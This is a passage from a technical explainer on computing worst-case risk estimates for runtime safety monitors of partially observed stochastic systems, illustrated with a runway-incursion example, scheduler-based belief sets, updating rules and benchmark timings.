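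Such a bound applies before the run and does not account for what happens during it. Feng, An and Xu (2025), in *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions*, update it with observations, each of which places the state in some region at a known time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of failure given the observations is the probability of both failure and the observations, divided by the probability of the observations. They compute an upper bound *p* on the numerator and a lower bound *q* on the denominator, which guarantees safety with probability at least 1 − *p*/*q*. Suppose the robot takes one step from position 3 and a sensor places it at 4 or beyond. Then *q* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the guarantee falls from 0.7 to 0.6. If the sensor places it at 2 or below, the guarantee rises to 0.8.

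The slow part, finding a barrier function for the time after the last observation, happens before the run. When an observation arrives, the program works backwards from it to the start, setting the value to zero for any state that contradicts an observation. For a single known starting state, *p*/*q* is the trace risk with the barrier function as the state risk. If the start is only known to lie in a region, the bound can become much looser, because *p* comes from the worst start for failure and *q* from the start that makes the observations least likely. Suppose the joint probability of failure and the observations is 0.02 from one start and 0.005 from another, and the probability of the observations alone is 0.10 and 0.02. The true risks are 0.20 and 0.25, but the bound is 0.02/0.02 = 1, which gives no information about the risk.

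Feng and colleagues tried the method on nine small systems with one to three variables, including two versions of the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test case in control theory. Preparation took between 0.8 and 15 seconds. Each update took at most 0.05 seconds with two observations but between 0.2 and 5.6 seconds with five, because the program goes back to the start every time. The forward filter, by contrast, does the same amount of work for every reading. In one system the guaranteed probability of staying safe rose from 0.436 without observations to 0.873 after five, and in another it fell from 0.246 to 0.056. The published results give these bounds but not the true probabilities, so they show that the estimates respond to observations but not how accurate they are.

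This method assumes that observations may be vague but are never wrong, but the runway camera sometimes reports vehicles that are not there. The backward calculation could use the camera's error rates in place of the zeros, though Feng and colleagues do not develop this. They also assume that the system would detect immediately if it had entered an unsafe state. That is reasonable if "unsafe" means a collision, but not if it means a vehicle standing on the runway, because the monitor is trying to estimate whether a vehicle is there.

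## What if nobody knows how likely each move is?

Forward filtering requires a probability for every move, and an open choice such as the driver's does not have one. An airport could count how often vehicles at a crossing have rolled forward, but the count would mix drivers who had a clearance, drivers who misheard a clearance, and drivers who saw the aircraft's lights and stopped. The monitor has no information about which kind of driver is at the crossing.

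For this reason Gürtler and Kaminski (2026), in *noDice*, assign no probabilities to the driver's choice of speed in their version of the runway problem. A vehicle starts to the left of the runway and at each of three steps moves one position to the right, with probability 0.5 if driven slowly and 0.75 if driven fast. The sensor reports the true position 90% of the time and otherwise a random one. It reports "left", "on the runway" and then "right". With the most dangerous choice of speeds, the probability that the vehicle is still on the runway is 3.6%. If a fair coin picks the speed at each step, it is about 2.2%. Gürtler and Kaminski warn that in other programs, replacing an unknown choice with a coin flip can make the result arbitrarily low.

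### The largest risk over all schedulers

In symbols, the worst-case trace risk of Junges and colleagues is

R(τ) = max over σ of Σ *b*σ(*s*) × *r*(*s*)

Here τ is the trace, σ is a scheduler, *b*σ(*s*) is the belief in state *s* after that trace under that scheduler, and *r*(*s*) is the state risk. Taking the maximum guarantees that if R(τ) is below the alarm limit, the risk is below it under every behaviour the model allows. This guarantee holds only as far as the model's remaining probabilities are right.

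On the small runway, two decisions affect the belief after two "blocked" readings. The driver decides before scan 1, and again before scan 2 if the vehicle is still clear. The table lists the four schedulers that never randomise.

| Choice before scan 1 | Choice before scan 2, if clear | Probability of "blocked, blocked" | Belief in "blocked" at scan 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Wait | 0.057 | 0.801 |
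| Wait | Go | 0.082 | 0.906 |
| Go | Wait | 0.217 | 0.905 |
| Go | Go | 0.231 | 0.920 |

The monitor can therefore only narrow the probability that the runway is blocked to between 0.80 and 0.92. The range is wider after other traces. It is 0.50 to 0.90 after "clear, blocked" and 0.03 to 0.19 after "clear, clear".

The risk at touchdown also depends on the driver's later choices. The worst-case state risks two scans before touchdown are 0.56 from "blocked" and 0.55 from "clear", so the worst-case trace risk is 0.92 × 0.56 + 0.08 × 0.55, or about 0.56. For a driver who always waits, it was 0.35. If the driver could have done anything up to scan 2 but were certain to wait from then on, the largest risk would be 0.92 × 0.40 + 0.08 × 0.15 = 0.38. So of the 0.21 difference, 0.03 comes from not knowing what the driver did up to scan 2, and 0.18 comes from not knowing what the driver will do after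 it.

### Why only the corners matter

A driver may also choose at random, so there are infinitely many schedulers. Suppose half of all drivers always wait and the other half always go. After two "blocked" readings, the probability that the runway is blocked is 0.90. This is closer to the 0.92 for a driver who always goes than to the 0.80 for one who always waits, because the two readings are four times as likely with a driver who always goes.

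Mixing two schedulers cannot raise the belief in "blocked" above the higher of their two beliefs, though. The belief is the probability that the trace occurs and the runway is blocked, divided by the probability that the trace occurs. Mixing averages the numerators and the denominators with the same weights, so the new ratio always lies between the two original ratios. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) proves more generally that a mixture of schedulers never has a higher conditional probability than the scheduler in it with the highest one. The worst case therefore always occurs under some scheduler that makes definite choices.

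With two states, the beliefs form an interval, and the monitor only needs to store its two ends. With three states, a belief takes two numbers and the set is a polygon; with four, it is a solid with flat faces. The corners are the beliefs that are not mixtures of other beliefs in the set. Junges and colleagues prove that the number of corners is always finite, and that the corners after the next reading all come from the corners before it. A monitor can therefore store only the corners, update each one for every combination of definite choices, and discard any result that is not a corner of the new set. On the small runway, it would discard 0.905 and 0.906 and never store more than two beliefs.

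The number of stored beliefs can grow much faster in larger models. Each belief can lead to as many new ones as there are combinations of choices, which is 1,024 for ten states with two choices each. Discarding the interior points helps only if many of the new beliefs are interior.

### A small model with very many corners

Junges and colleagues construct a family of models in which none of them is. The model for *n* = 3 has seven states: a starting state and three pairs, each with a "high" and a "low" state. From the starting state, the system enters each pair with probability 1/3. The scheduler chooses, separately for each pair, whether the system goes to the high or the low state. The sensor always returns the same reading, A.

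After the trace "A, A, A", each pair has probability 1/3, and nothing in the readings indicates how the scheduler chose. One possible belief puts 1/3 on each of "high" in pair 1, "low" in pair 2 and "low" in pair 3. There are eight such beliefs, since each of the three pairs has two options. Any possible belief is determined by the probabilities of the three high states, each of which can be anything from 0 to 1/3. The possible beliefs therefore form a cube with those eight at its corners.

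A model with *n* pairs has 2*n* + 1 states and 2ⁿ corners, so 30 pairs give 61 states and more than a billion corners. This family was designed to be hard. In the simpler of the two airport models, the driver's choices barely affect the belief, so the set stays small. But no method that stores every corner is guaranteed to stay small on all models.

Junges and colleagues prove that on some models the monitor cannot drop even one harmless-looking corner without risking an underestimate later. Their proof adds final states to the construction. In a slightly simplified version, the system goes through a series of randomly chosen tests after the third reading, and the sensor reports each test. The test "high 1" sends the system to a failure state if it is in the high state of pair 1, sends it to a safe state if it is in the low one, and does nothing if it is in another pair. The test "low 1"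 swaps the two outcomes for pair 1, and the other pairs have tests of their own. The state risk is 1 for failure and 0 for everything else, so just after "A, A, A" all eight corners have risk 0. Suppose the tests "high 1", "low 2" and "low 3" follow.

| Scheduler's choices in pairs 1, 2 and 3 | Risk after the three tests |
|---|---|
| high, low, low | 1 |
| low, low, low; high, high, low; high, low, high | 2/3 |
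| low, high, low; low, low, high; high, high, high | 1/3 |
| low, high, high | 0 |

A monitor that had dropped the corner "high, low, low" would report 2/3 instead of 1, so with an alarm limit of 0.8 it would fail to raise the alarm. Dropping any other corner would cause the same error for some other series of tests. But the loss from dropping a single corner is only 1/*n*, or about 0.03 with 30 pairs. The theorem rules out exact shortcuts but leaves room for approximate ones with a small error bound.

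Rounding small probabilities to zero can leave the monitor with a badly wrong belief or none at all. In another of their examples, the belief after two readings puts probability 3/4 on one state and 1/4 on another. If the monitor rounds the 1/4 to zero and the next reading can only come from the removed state, the calculation treats the trace as impossible and produces no belief. Rounding much smaller probabilities can also cause large errors. Suppose a hazardous state has probability 0.001, and the next reading has probability 0.8 there and 0.0001 everywhere else. The correct belief in the hazard jumps to 0.89, but a monitor that rounded it to zero still reports 0. If the state risk is a probability, the error cannot exceed 1, but if it is an expected cost or delay of any size, the error has no limit.

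An approximation that can only overestimate the risk is safer. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses one for a *shield*, a program that blocks actions it cannot show to be safe. Here the probabilities of the moves are known and the perception system's error rates are uncertain, but the result is again a set of beliefs. The exact set is generally too complicated to compute, so the shield uses a simpler set that is certain to contain it, and allows an action only if it is safe enough for every belief in the larger set. This works on the paper's smaller models but is too slow on the largest. A faster version that samples beliefs from the set handles larger models, but the samples may miss the worst belief, so it has no guarantee.

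Another idea is to store the faces of the set instead of its corners. The cube has eight corners but only six faces, each described by an inequality that sets a lower or upper limit on one of the three numbers. With 30 pairs, there would be 60 inequalities and about a billion corners. Junges and colleagues leave open whether a monitor could update such a list efficiently in general. Their own solution computes the worst case for the whole trace at once, without using the set of beliefs, and the work grows only polynomially.

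### When a harmless vehicle gives a risk of 1

The worst-case definition can give startling answers, whatever algorithm computes it. Suppose the runway is blocked with probability 0.01, and the camera never errs but reports only whether a vehicle is in view. A vehicle on the runway is always in view. If the vehicle is clear of the runway, its driver may stay in view or leave it, and the model gives no probability for that choice.

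The camera reports a vehicle. If clear vehicles stay in view with probability *q*, Bayes' rule gives

P(blocked, given a sighting) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99*q*)

| Probability *q* that a clear vehicle stays in view | Probability of a sighting | Probability of "blocked" after a sighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.0199 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1 |

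The maximum is in the last row. If every clear vehicle drives out of view, only vehicles on the runway can be seen, so a sighting proves that the runway is blocked. The worst-case probability, as defined, is therefore 1. The scheduler reaches this value only by removing the harmless sightings, since the probability that a vehicle is on the runway is 0.01 in every row. The definition divides by the probability of the trace and takes the maximum however small that probability is.

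If clear vehicles in reality always stay in view, a vehicle is in sight on every approach. The monitor then aborts every landing at any alarm limit below 1, and 99 out of 100 aborts are unnecessary.

Gürtler and Kaminski show the same mechanism in a four-line program. With probability 1/2, the program returns "true" with probability 0.75. Otherwise the scheduler picks one of two branches. In branch A, the required observation occurs with probability 0.5, and the program then returns "true" with probability 0.5. In branch B, both probabilities are 0.05. Once the observation has occurred, branch A is ten times as likely as branch B to return "true". For the whole program, though, the conditional probability of "true" is 0.667 with branch A and 0.717 with branch B, because branch B rarely produces the observation and so barely lowers the 0.75 from the other half of the program. A method that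 picks the riskiest option one step at a time would choose branch A, even though branch B makes the overall risk higher.

This over-caution doesn't occur on the small runway with its two "blocked" readings, because the scheduler that always goes produces both the highest belief in "blocked" and the highest probability of the trace, 0.231. The estimate becomes over-cautious when the riskiest scheduler makes the trace unlikely.

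### Should a monitor accept this?

Statisticians studied this problem before runtime-monitoring researchers did. Their sets of probability distributions correspond to a monitor's schedulers, and the standard way to update such a set is the *generalised Bayes rule*. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) defines the upper probability of an event under this rule as the largest conditional probability, given the observation, under any distribution in the set. When every state's risk is 0 or 1, the worst-case trace risk is exactly this upper probability.

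The best defence of the rule comes from de Cooman and Zaffalon, in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*. Their example closely resembles the runway sighting. One patient in a hundred has a disease, and a test detects it without error, but this patient's result is missing. If results go missing at random, the probability of disease is still 1%. If only positive results go missing, it is 100%, and if only negative ones do, it is 0%. De Cooman and Zaffalon accept the whole range from 0% to 100% as the correct answer, because nobody has said why results go missing. A narrower answer would contain an unstated assumption. They recommend finding out more about the test, and point out that further information can narrow the range but never contradict it.

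Another reason to take the highest risk over all schedulers is that the guarantee no longer holds if the monitor discards a scheduler for making the trace unlikely and the driver does behave like that scheduler. Skurka and colleagues also take the highest risk when the model gives ranges of probabilities instead of open choices.

Kovach (2021), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, objects that the generalised rule, which he calls full Bayesian updating, treats all distributions as equally plausible even after evidence that was very unlikely under some of them. In the runway example, a sighting had probability 0.01 under the scheduler that gives the probability of 1, but was certain under the scheduler that keeps vehicles in view. The opposite extreme, *maximum-likelihood updating*, keeps only the distributions that gave the observation its highest probability. Kovach proposes a threshold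 between the two, keeping each distribution that gave the observation at least a fraction ρ of that highest probability. On the runway this caps the worst case at 0.01/ρ for any ρ of at least 0.01. Cheng (2019), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, instead shrinks the whole set part of the way towards its most likely members.

| Updating rule | Values of *q* it keeps after a sighting | Worst-case probability of "blocked" |
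|---|---|---|
| Generalised Bayes | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Threshold, ρ = 0.1 | about 0.09 to 1 | 0.10 |
| Shrinking, one tenth of the way | 0.1 to 1 | 0.09 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1 only | 0.01 |

These rules have drawbacks, which Gong and Meng show with the puzzle of the three prisoners. One of A, B and C, chosen at random, will receive parole, and the other two will die. A asks the guard to name one of the others who will die, and the guard says "B". Nobody knows the probability δ that the guard says "B" when A is the one paroled and either name would be true. Given the guard's answer, A's chance of living is δ/(1 + δ), which could be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule, one of the alternatives to the generalised rule, in effect assumes δ = 1 and gives exactly 1/2. It also gives 1/2 if the guard says "C", so A's chance rises from 1/3 to 1/2 either way. Someone who bets by these numbers is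 certain to lose. Before the answer, they would pay 0.65 for a ticket worth 1 if A dies. After either answer, they would pay 0.49 for a ticket worth 1 if A lives. They spend 1.14 in total and collect 1 whether A lives or dies.

The generalised rule avoids this problem but has an odd property called *dilation*. Before the guard speaks, A's chance of living is exactly 1/3, and after either answer it is a range from 0 to 1/2. Suppose "A lives" were the hazard and the alarm limit were 0.4. A worst-case monitor would stay silent before the reading and sound the alarm after it, whatever the reading was, which would be hard to justify to a pilot.

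Thresholds also make the result depend on the order in which the evidence arrives. Kovach shows that only full Bayesian updating is guaranteed to avoid this. In the small runway example, suppose the driver either always waits or always goes, and the monitor applies a threshold of 0.7 after every reading. The camera reports "clear", "blocked", "blocked". The first reading has probability 0.83 for the waiting driver and 0.55 for the going driver, a ratio of 0.66, so the monitor permanently discards the going driver. But the full trace has probability 0.05 for the waiting driver and 0.13 for the going driver, so a monitor that applied the threshold only after the third reading would have discarded the waiting driver instead. The first monitor estimates the probability of a blocked runway at 0.81, and the second at 0.92.

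Abstract principles do not settle the matter either. For a single distribution, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen showed that ordinary conditioning follows from two modest requirements, that the observed event get probability 1 and that the answer not depend on how the situation is described. In *Updating Sets of Probabilities*, Grove and Halpern (2009) found that seven different rules for updating sets of distributions meet both requirements, including maximum likelihood. They needed seven requirements to single out conditioning each distribution separately, and called these far less compelling. One of the seven is that the rule update each distribution without regard to the others, which Kovach disputes. A second rule also qualifies if the last of the seven requirements is dropped. It keeps only the distributions that gave the observation probability 1, and would give 0.01 on the runway.

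For a monitor, it seems better to keep the cautious rule and repair the model. The sighting example goes wrong because the model allows a driver who *always* leaves the camera's view, and airport recordings could show whether that is credible. If at least one clear vehicle in ten stays in view, the worst case falls from 1 to 0.09. A threshold of 0.1 gives almost the same number, but recordings can't show that 0.1 is the right threshold.

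## Can the worst-case risk be computed in time?

A monitor that follows the cautious rule must find the largest risk over all schedulers before the next reading arrives. Storing the corner points of the belief set can take too much memory, as in the model with 61 states and more than a billion corners. Junges and colleagues therefore developed a second method that stores no beliefs. It combines the model and the trace into a larger model, in which the trace risk is the largest probability of reaching a particular state. Model checkers have long been able to compute such probabilities.

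### Why two separate maximums do not work

For a single scheduler, a program can compute the probability that the trace occurs and the runway is blocked, and divide it by the probability that the trace occurs.

When choices are open, the numerator and denominator must come from the same scheduler, so maximising them separately can give the wrong risk. For the sighting where clear vehicles may leave the camera's view, the worst-case risk is 1, but the largest numerator is 0.01 and the largest denominator is 1, which gives 0.01, a hundred times too low. Dividing the largest numerator by the smallest denominator never underestimates the risk, but the result can exceed 1. On the small runway after two "blocked" readings, it is 0.212/0.0569, or 3.7.

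Early methods tried a large set of schedulers one by one, which takes exponential time. The researchers who studied information leakage in 2011 suspected that the problem was inherently hard. In 2014 Baier, Klein and colleagues showed that it was not, in *Computing Conditional Probabilities in Markovian Models Efficiently*. Junges and colleagues adapted their construction to traces.

### Building the larger model

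The construction is easiest to follow in the runway example when the driver always waits and the trace is "blocked, blocked". At first, the monitor only has to compute the probability that the runway is blocked at scan 2.

The first step splits each state into states that each have exactly one reading. "Clear" becomes "clear, reported clear" and "clear, reported blocked", and "blocked" splits in the same way. The probabilities of the moves now include the camera's errors. If the driver waits, the vehicle stays clear with probability 0.9, and the camera then wrongly reports "blocked" with probability 0.1, so the move to "clear, reported blocked" has probability 0.09.

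Next, the method *unrolls* the split model by making one copy for each reading. A move from the copy for scan 1 always leads to the copy for scan 2. The unrolled runway has nine states, the known start plus four at each of the two scans.

The third step adds two end states, "danger" and "safe". Each state at the last scan leads to "danger" with probability equal to its state risk, and otherwise to "safe". Here the state risk is 1 if the runway is blocked and 0 if it is clear. If the state risks are not probabilities, the method first divides them and the alarm limit by the largest state risk.

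The fourth step deals with states that contradict the trace. Their usual moves disappear, and they lead back to the start instead.

| State at scan 1 | Probability from the start, driver waits | Next move after the reading "blocked" |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, reported clear | 0.81 | Back to the start |
| Clear, reported blocked | 0.09 | On to scan 2 |
| Blocked, reported blocked | 0.08 | On to scan 2 |
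| Blocked, reported clear | 0.02 | Back to the start |

The same happens at scan 2, where only the two states reported "blocked" may go on to an end state. Finally, a program computes the largest probability of ever reaching "danger".

### Why starting again is the same as conditioning

One could estimate the risk without a formula by simulating many approaches, discarding those whose readings differ from the trace, and finding what fraction of the rest end with a blocked runway. Statisticians call this *rejection sampling*. The moves back to the start do the same thing within the model. As Baier and colleagues point out, discarding the runs that violate the condition does not change the proportions among the rest.

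On the runway, one pass through the model matches both readings with probability 0.0569. It matches both and ends with a blocked runway with probability 0.0456. With the remaining probability of 0.9431 the pass fails, and the next one faces exactly the same odds. The probability *x* of eventually reaching "danger" therefore satisfies

*x* = 0.0456 + 0.9431*x*

The solution is 0.0456/0.0569, or 0.80, which is what forward filtering gave. A run needs about 18 passes on average. The last move leads to "danger" with probability 0.40 from "blocked" and 0.15 from "clear", so a pass reaches "danger" with probability 0.0456 × 0.40 + 0.0113 × 0.15 = 0.0199. Dividing by 0.0569 gives a touchdown risk of 0.35, the same as before.

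When the model leaves choices open, a scheduler cannot raise the worst-case risk by behaving differently after a restart. For example, if the driver waits on the first pass and always goes on later ones, the result is 0.0456 + 0.9431 × 0.92 = 0.91, slightly below the 0.92 for always going. Every restart leads to the same situation, so the same choice is best each time. Junges and colleagues prove that a worst-case scheduler needs to consider only the present state and the number of readings so far.

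The sighting example also gives the same answer as before. A clear vehicle that leaves the view returns to the start, and a scheduler that maximises danger always picks this restart, so *x* = 0.01 + 0.99*x*, which gives *x* = 1.

### Solving for the largest probability

When the driver may wait or go, the program has one unknown for each state and one inequality for each choice. Let *x* be the largest probability of reaching "danger" from the start. Let *b* and *c* be the largest probabilities of reaching "danger" from scan 1 after the camera has reported "blocked", where *b* is for a vehicle that is really on the runway and *c* is for one that is really clear.

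| State | Choice | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked at scan 1 | none | *b* ≥ 0.48 + 0.48*x* |
| Clear at scan 1 | wait | *c* ≥ 0.08 + 0.83*x* |
| Clear at scan 1 | go | *c* ≥ 0.40 + 0.55*x* |
| Start | wait | *x* ≥ 0.08*b* + 0.09*c* + 0.83*x* |
| Start | go | *x* ≥ 0.40*b* + 0.05*c* + 0.55*x* |

In the third row, for example, if the driver goes, the probability that the driver is on the runway and the camera correctly reports it is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The camera reports "clear" with probability 0.55, which sends the run back to the start. With the remaining probability of 0.05, the runway is clear but the camera reports it blocked, and the run ends in "safe", which adds nothing.

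Each value must be at least as large as what any available choice would give. The smallest values that satisfy all five inequalities are the probabilities. Here *x* = 0.92, the same worst case as in the table of four schedulers. Minimising a sum of unknowns under such inequalities is a *linear program*, which computers can solve in polynomial time.

The size of this program grows with the number of states times the number of readings. The model with 61 states and over a billion corners after three readings needs at most 61 × 3 + 2 = 185 states when unrolled. Junges and colleagues also show that deciding whether the trace risk exceeds a limit is *P-complete*, meaning that it can be solved in polynomial time and that every other problem solvable in polynomial time can be translated into it. Most computer scientists therefore doubt that spreading the work over many processors could drastically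 cut the time.

To provide this guarantee, the method needs a copy of the model for every reading so far, unlike a filter, and must solve a slightly larger problem each time a new reading arrives. Even in the best case, its memory use grows in proportion to the length of the trace. That is tolerable for a landing that lasts a few minutes, but not for a monitor that runs for months without a reset.

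The copies can be smaller than the full model because they need only the states that fit the readings and that some path can reach. The airport model has 20,910 states, so 500 full copies would have more than ten million, but the unrolled model had 1,075 on average. Skurka and colleagues use the same construction for models with ranges of probabilities, and van der Maas and Junges use unrolling to check monitors before deployment.

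### What happened on the test models

Junges and colleagues built both methods on the model checker Storm and compared them on eight models from three families: airport, refuelling (the robot that may drain its battery) and evasion (the robot that may collide with another). In evasion I, the monitor cannot observe the other robot's intended direction, and in evasion V it sees that robot only when the robot is close. The B versions of the airport and refuelling models use the sensor with two internal states.

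For each model, a simulator produced 50 random traces of up to 500 readings, making every open choice at random. The programs ran on one core of a laptop and had one second to return a risk after each reading. A trace counts as finished only if the program never missed that limit. The table gives the number of traces finished at 500 readings.

| Model | States | Filtering | Unrolling, exact solver | Unrolling, approximate solver |
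|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport A | 20,910 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Airport B, smaller | 20,232 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Airport B, larger | 41,820 | 0 | 11 | 50 |
| Refuelling A | 45,073 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Refuelling B | 90,145 | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| Evasion I | 377,101 | 50 | 45 | 43 |
| Evasion V, smaller | 1,001 | 25 | 50 | 47 |
| Evasion V, larger | 2,161 | 1 | 49 | 35 |

Filtering finished none of the airport B traces, even at 100 readings, while unrolling with the exact solver finished all 50 of them at that length in both versions of the model. The number of states does not reliably predict which method will finish. Filtering finished every trace on the largest model but had trouble with the two smallest. The outcome depends on how many states remain possible after the readings and how much the open choices can shift the probabilities between them. In refuelling A, as in airport A, the choices hardly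 affect the belief, so the filter stored only a few beliefs at a time. In evasion V, every trace that the filter finished had narrowed the possibilities to a single state by the end, while the beliefs covered more than five states on the traces it did not finish.

Filtering was often the better choice where it worked. It needed 3.7 seconds in total for a 500-reading trace of airport A, against 7.5 seconds for unrolling with the exact solver. In evasion I it needed 5.1 seconds, against 22.4 for the traces that unrolling finished. When it did not discard interior points, the filter finished no airport A trace and only one refuelling A trace, even at 100 readings.

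A longer trace does not always make the next answer slower to compute. In the smaller airport B model, the exact solver took 0.09 seconds on average at the 100th reading and 0.01 seconds at the 500th, although the unrolled model had almost tripled in size. The computation is hard when several states are still plausible, which at an airport is also when the pilot most needs an answer.

These experiments measure speed. They cannot show whether the risk estimates would suit a real airport, because the traces came from the same models that the monitor used. Choosing every open action at random also produces few traces in which a driver consistently behaves badly.

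### Unlikely traces

The approximate solver finished every trace of the larger airport B model. On the larger evasion V model, it failed on 15 of the 50 traces, while the exact solver failed on one. Junges and colleagues attribute such failures to unlikely observations. When a trace has a low probability, almost every pass through the model ends in a restart, so the program must account for a very long series of passes.

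*Value iteration*, the usual approximate method, starts with a value of 0 for every state except "danger" and then updates all values repeatedly. Even if one round carried the values through the whole unrolled model, the estimate after *k* rounds would include only the runs that succeed within *k* passes. With two "blocked" readings and a waiting driver, 100 rounds give 0.799 instead of 0.801, which is good enough. After 20 "blocked" readings, only about one pass in 8 million matches the trace. The correct probability that the runway is blocked is then 0.91, but the estimate after a million rounds is only 0.11.

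A common rule, stopping when a round changes the estimate by less than one millionth, makes matters worse. Each round now changes the estimate by about one ten-millionth, so the program would stop almost immediately and report a risk near zero. The alarm would stay silent even after 20 consecutive reports of a vehicle. Standard value iteration approaches the answer from one side only, so it gives no bound on its error. *Sound Value Iteration* addresses this problem.

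The approximate solver in the 2021 experiments, *optimistic value iteration*, guesses an upper bound and tests it, so on difficult traces it tends to run out of time instead of returning a wrong number. The exact solver uses *policy iteration*. It fixes a scheduler, solves the resulting equations in exact fractions, switches any choice that would raise the risk, and repeats until no switch raises it. Rare traces do not distort its results, but computing with exact fractions is slow. On the larger airport B model, the exact solver exceeded the time limit on 39 of the 50 traces.

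### Removing the restarts

The restarts cause this trouble, and *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families* (Češka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to avoid them. A monitor often needs only to determine whether the risk exceeds its alarm limit λ. The risk is a fraction, and it exceeds λ exactly when its numerator minus λ times its denominator is positive. Unlike the fraction, this difference is easy to maximise in a single calculation.

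The method gives each path a score. A path that matches the trace scores 1 − λ if it reaches "danger" and −λ if it ends in "safe". A path that contradicts the trace scores 0. The risk exceeds the limit if some scheduler has a positive average score. Because contradicting paths now end, the unrolled model has no loops, and the program can work backwards through it once, as in the touchdown calculation.

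Suppose the limit is 0.9 and the driver may wait or go. A matching path then scores 0.1 if the runway is blocked at scan 2 and −0.9 if it is clear.

| State | Choice | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked at scan 1 | none | 0.48 × 0.1 − 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.012 |
| Clear at scan 1 | wait | 0.08 × 0.1 − 0.09 × 0.9 = −0.073 |
| Clear at scan 1 | go | 0.40 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 0.9 = −0.005 |
| Start | wait | 0.08 × 0.012 − 0.09 × 0.005 = 0.0005 |
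| Start | go | 0.40 × 0.012 − 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.0046 |

The best score at the start is positive, so the worst-case risk is above 0.9 and the monitor raises the alarm. With a limit of 0.95, the best score would be −0.0036, and the monitor would not raise the alarm. Both results are consistent with the worst-case risk of 0.92. Only the sign of the score matters, and the score is not a risk.

A scheduler under which the trace can never occur would score 0 at any limit, which would hide cases where all the relevant schedulers score below 0. The method therefore has to exclude it. Before the calculation, Češka and colleagues find the part of the model in which a scheduler could avoid the trace forever, and replace it with a single choice among the ways out. No such scheduler exists on the small runway.

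The program finds the risk by repeating the test, halving the range of possible answers each time. On the runway it would try 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375, which places the risk between the last two. Twenty tests are enough for an accuracy of one millionth. The program can often stop sooner, because a scheduler that is best at both ends of the remaining range is also best everywhere between them. Here this happens after six tests, when the range is 0.906 to 0.922 and the best scheduler at both ends is the driver who always goes. The program then computes the risk for that scheduler as 0.212/0.2305, or about 0.92.

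Češka and colleagues compared the methods on 318 problems, including runtime monitoring, network protocols and Bayesian networks (models of how uncertain events depend on one another). With ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the method with restarts gave wrong results on 171 of them. In nearly all cases, a result counted as wrong if its error was more than a tenth of a percent. The new method with repeated tests was correct every time. With exact fractions, it exceeded the ten-minute limit on 9 problems, compared with 60 for the older method.

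They also reran monitoring problems from 2021, with ten traces of 250 readings for each model. Besides the original program, they tried a version that keeps the restarts but first simplifies the model more thoroughly. The table gives the average time per trace in seconds for all three programs, run on the same machine.

| Model | Original program | Restarts, better preparation | No restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
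| Airport B | 21.7 | 6.71 | 0.42 |
| Refuelling A | 3.38 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Evasion I | 1.37 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Evasion V | 17.6 | 6.62 | 0.86 |

In the airport model, better preparation made the program about three times as fast, and removing the restarts made it another 16 times as fast. In the other three models, the two changes contributed more equally. The slowest evasion V trace took 1.71 seconds, down from 54.1. The slowest time matters more than the average for a monitor in use, because a single late answer can come after the moment to abort. However, ten traces per model are too few to establish a worst-case response time, and the unrolled model still grows with every reading.

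## Where does the model come from, and what if it is wrong?

Both ways of computing the worst-case risk take the model's probabilities as given. In the runway model, these are the camera's error rates and the probabilities of the vehicle's moves. At a real airport someone has to estimate both from data, and if the estimates are bad, even an exact calculation gives the wrong risk.

### Counting the camera's mistakes

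To measure a sensor's errors, engineers run it on cases with known answers and count how often it gives each reading. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet, an experimental neural network that Boeing uses to estimate an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway from camera images. They had 11,108 images labeled with the true values, and they sorted the headings into three classes. The table gives the counts and, in brackets, each count divided by its row total.

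| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) |
| Left | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0) |
| Right | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) |

The network is right 70% of the time overall, but 96% of the time when the aircraft is heading left and only 52% when it is heading right.

A monitor needs the figures in brackets, because forward filtering multiplies each state's probability by the chance of the reading in that state. Dividing by the column totals would instead give the chance of each state given the reading, which depends on the mix of test images. For example, 85% of the images that TaxiNet reported as straight really were straight, but that figure would change if the share of straight images in the test set were not 63%. In operation, the monitor uses its belief in place of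 that mix.

The table contains a zero because TaxiNet never reported "right" in 2,101 images of an aircraft heading left. The true error rate could still be as high as about 0.0014, with 95% confidence. A monitor that used the zero would rule out "left" after a single report of "right", however strong the earlier evidence for "left". Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that a formal proof about the network could justify the zero by showing that such errors never happen.

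They used the table to check the whole taxiing system before use, by computing the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. When they treated the figures as exact, a model checker needed less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps. When they computed confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images, the program could not get beyond 4 steps in two hours.

A single error table may also be too coarse. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. A table built from equal numbers of both would give 73%, which is too low for bright images and too high for dark ones. They build a separate table for each lighting condition and analyse a journey as a series of stretches, each with its own table. Errors can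 also depend on distance. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) describes earlier work in which the error table varies with distance, as the camera's errors do in the airport model of Junges and colleagues.

### Errors that repeat

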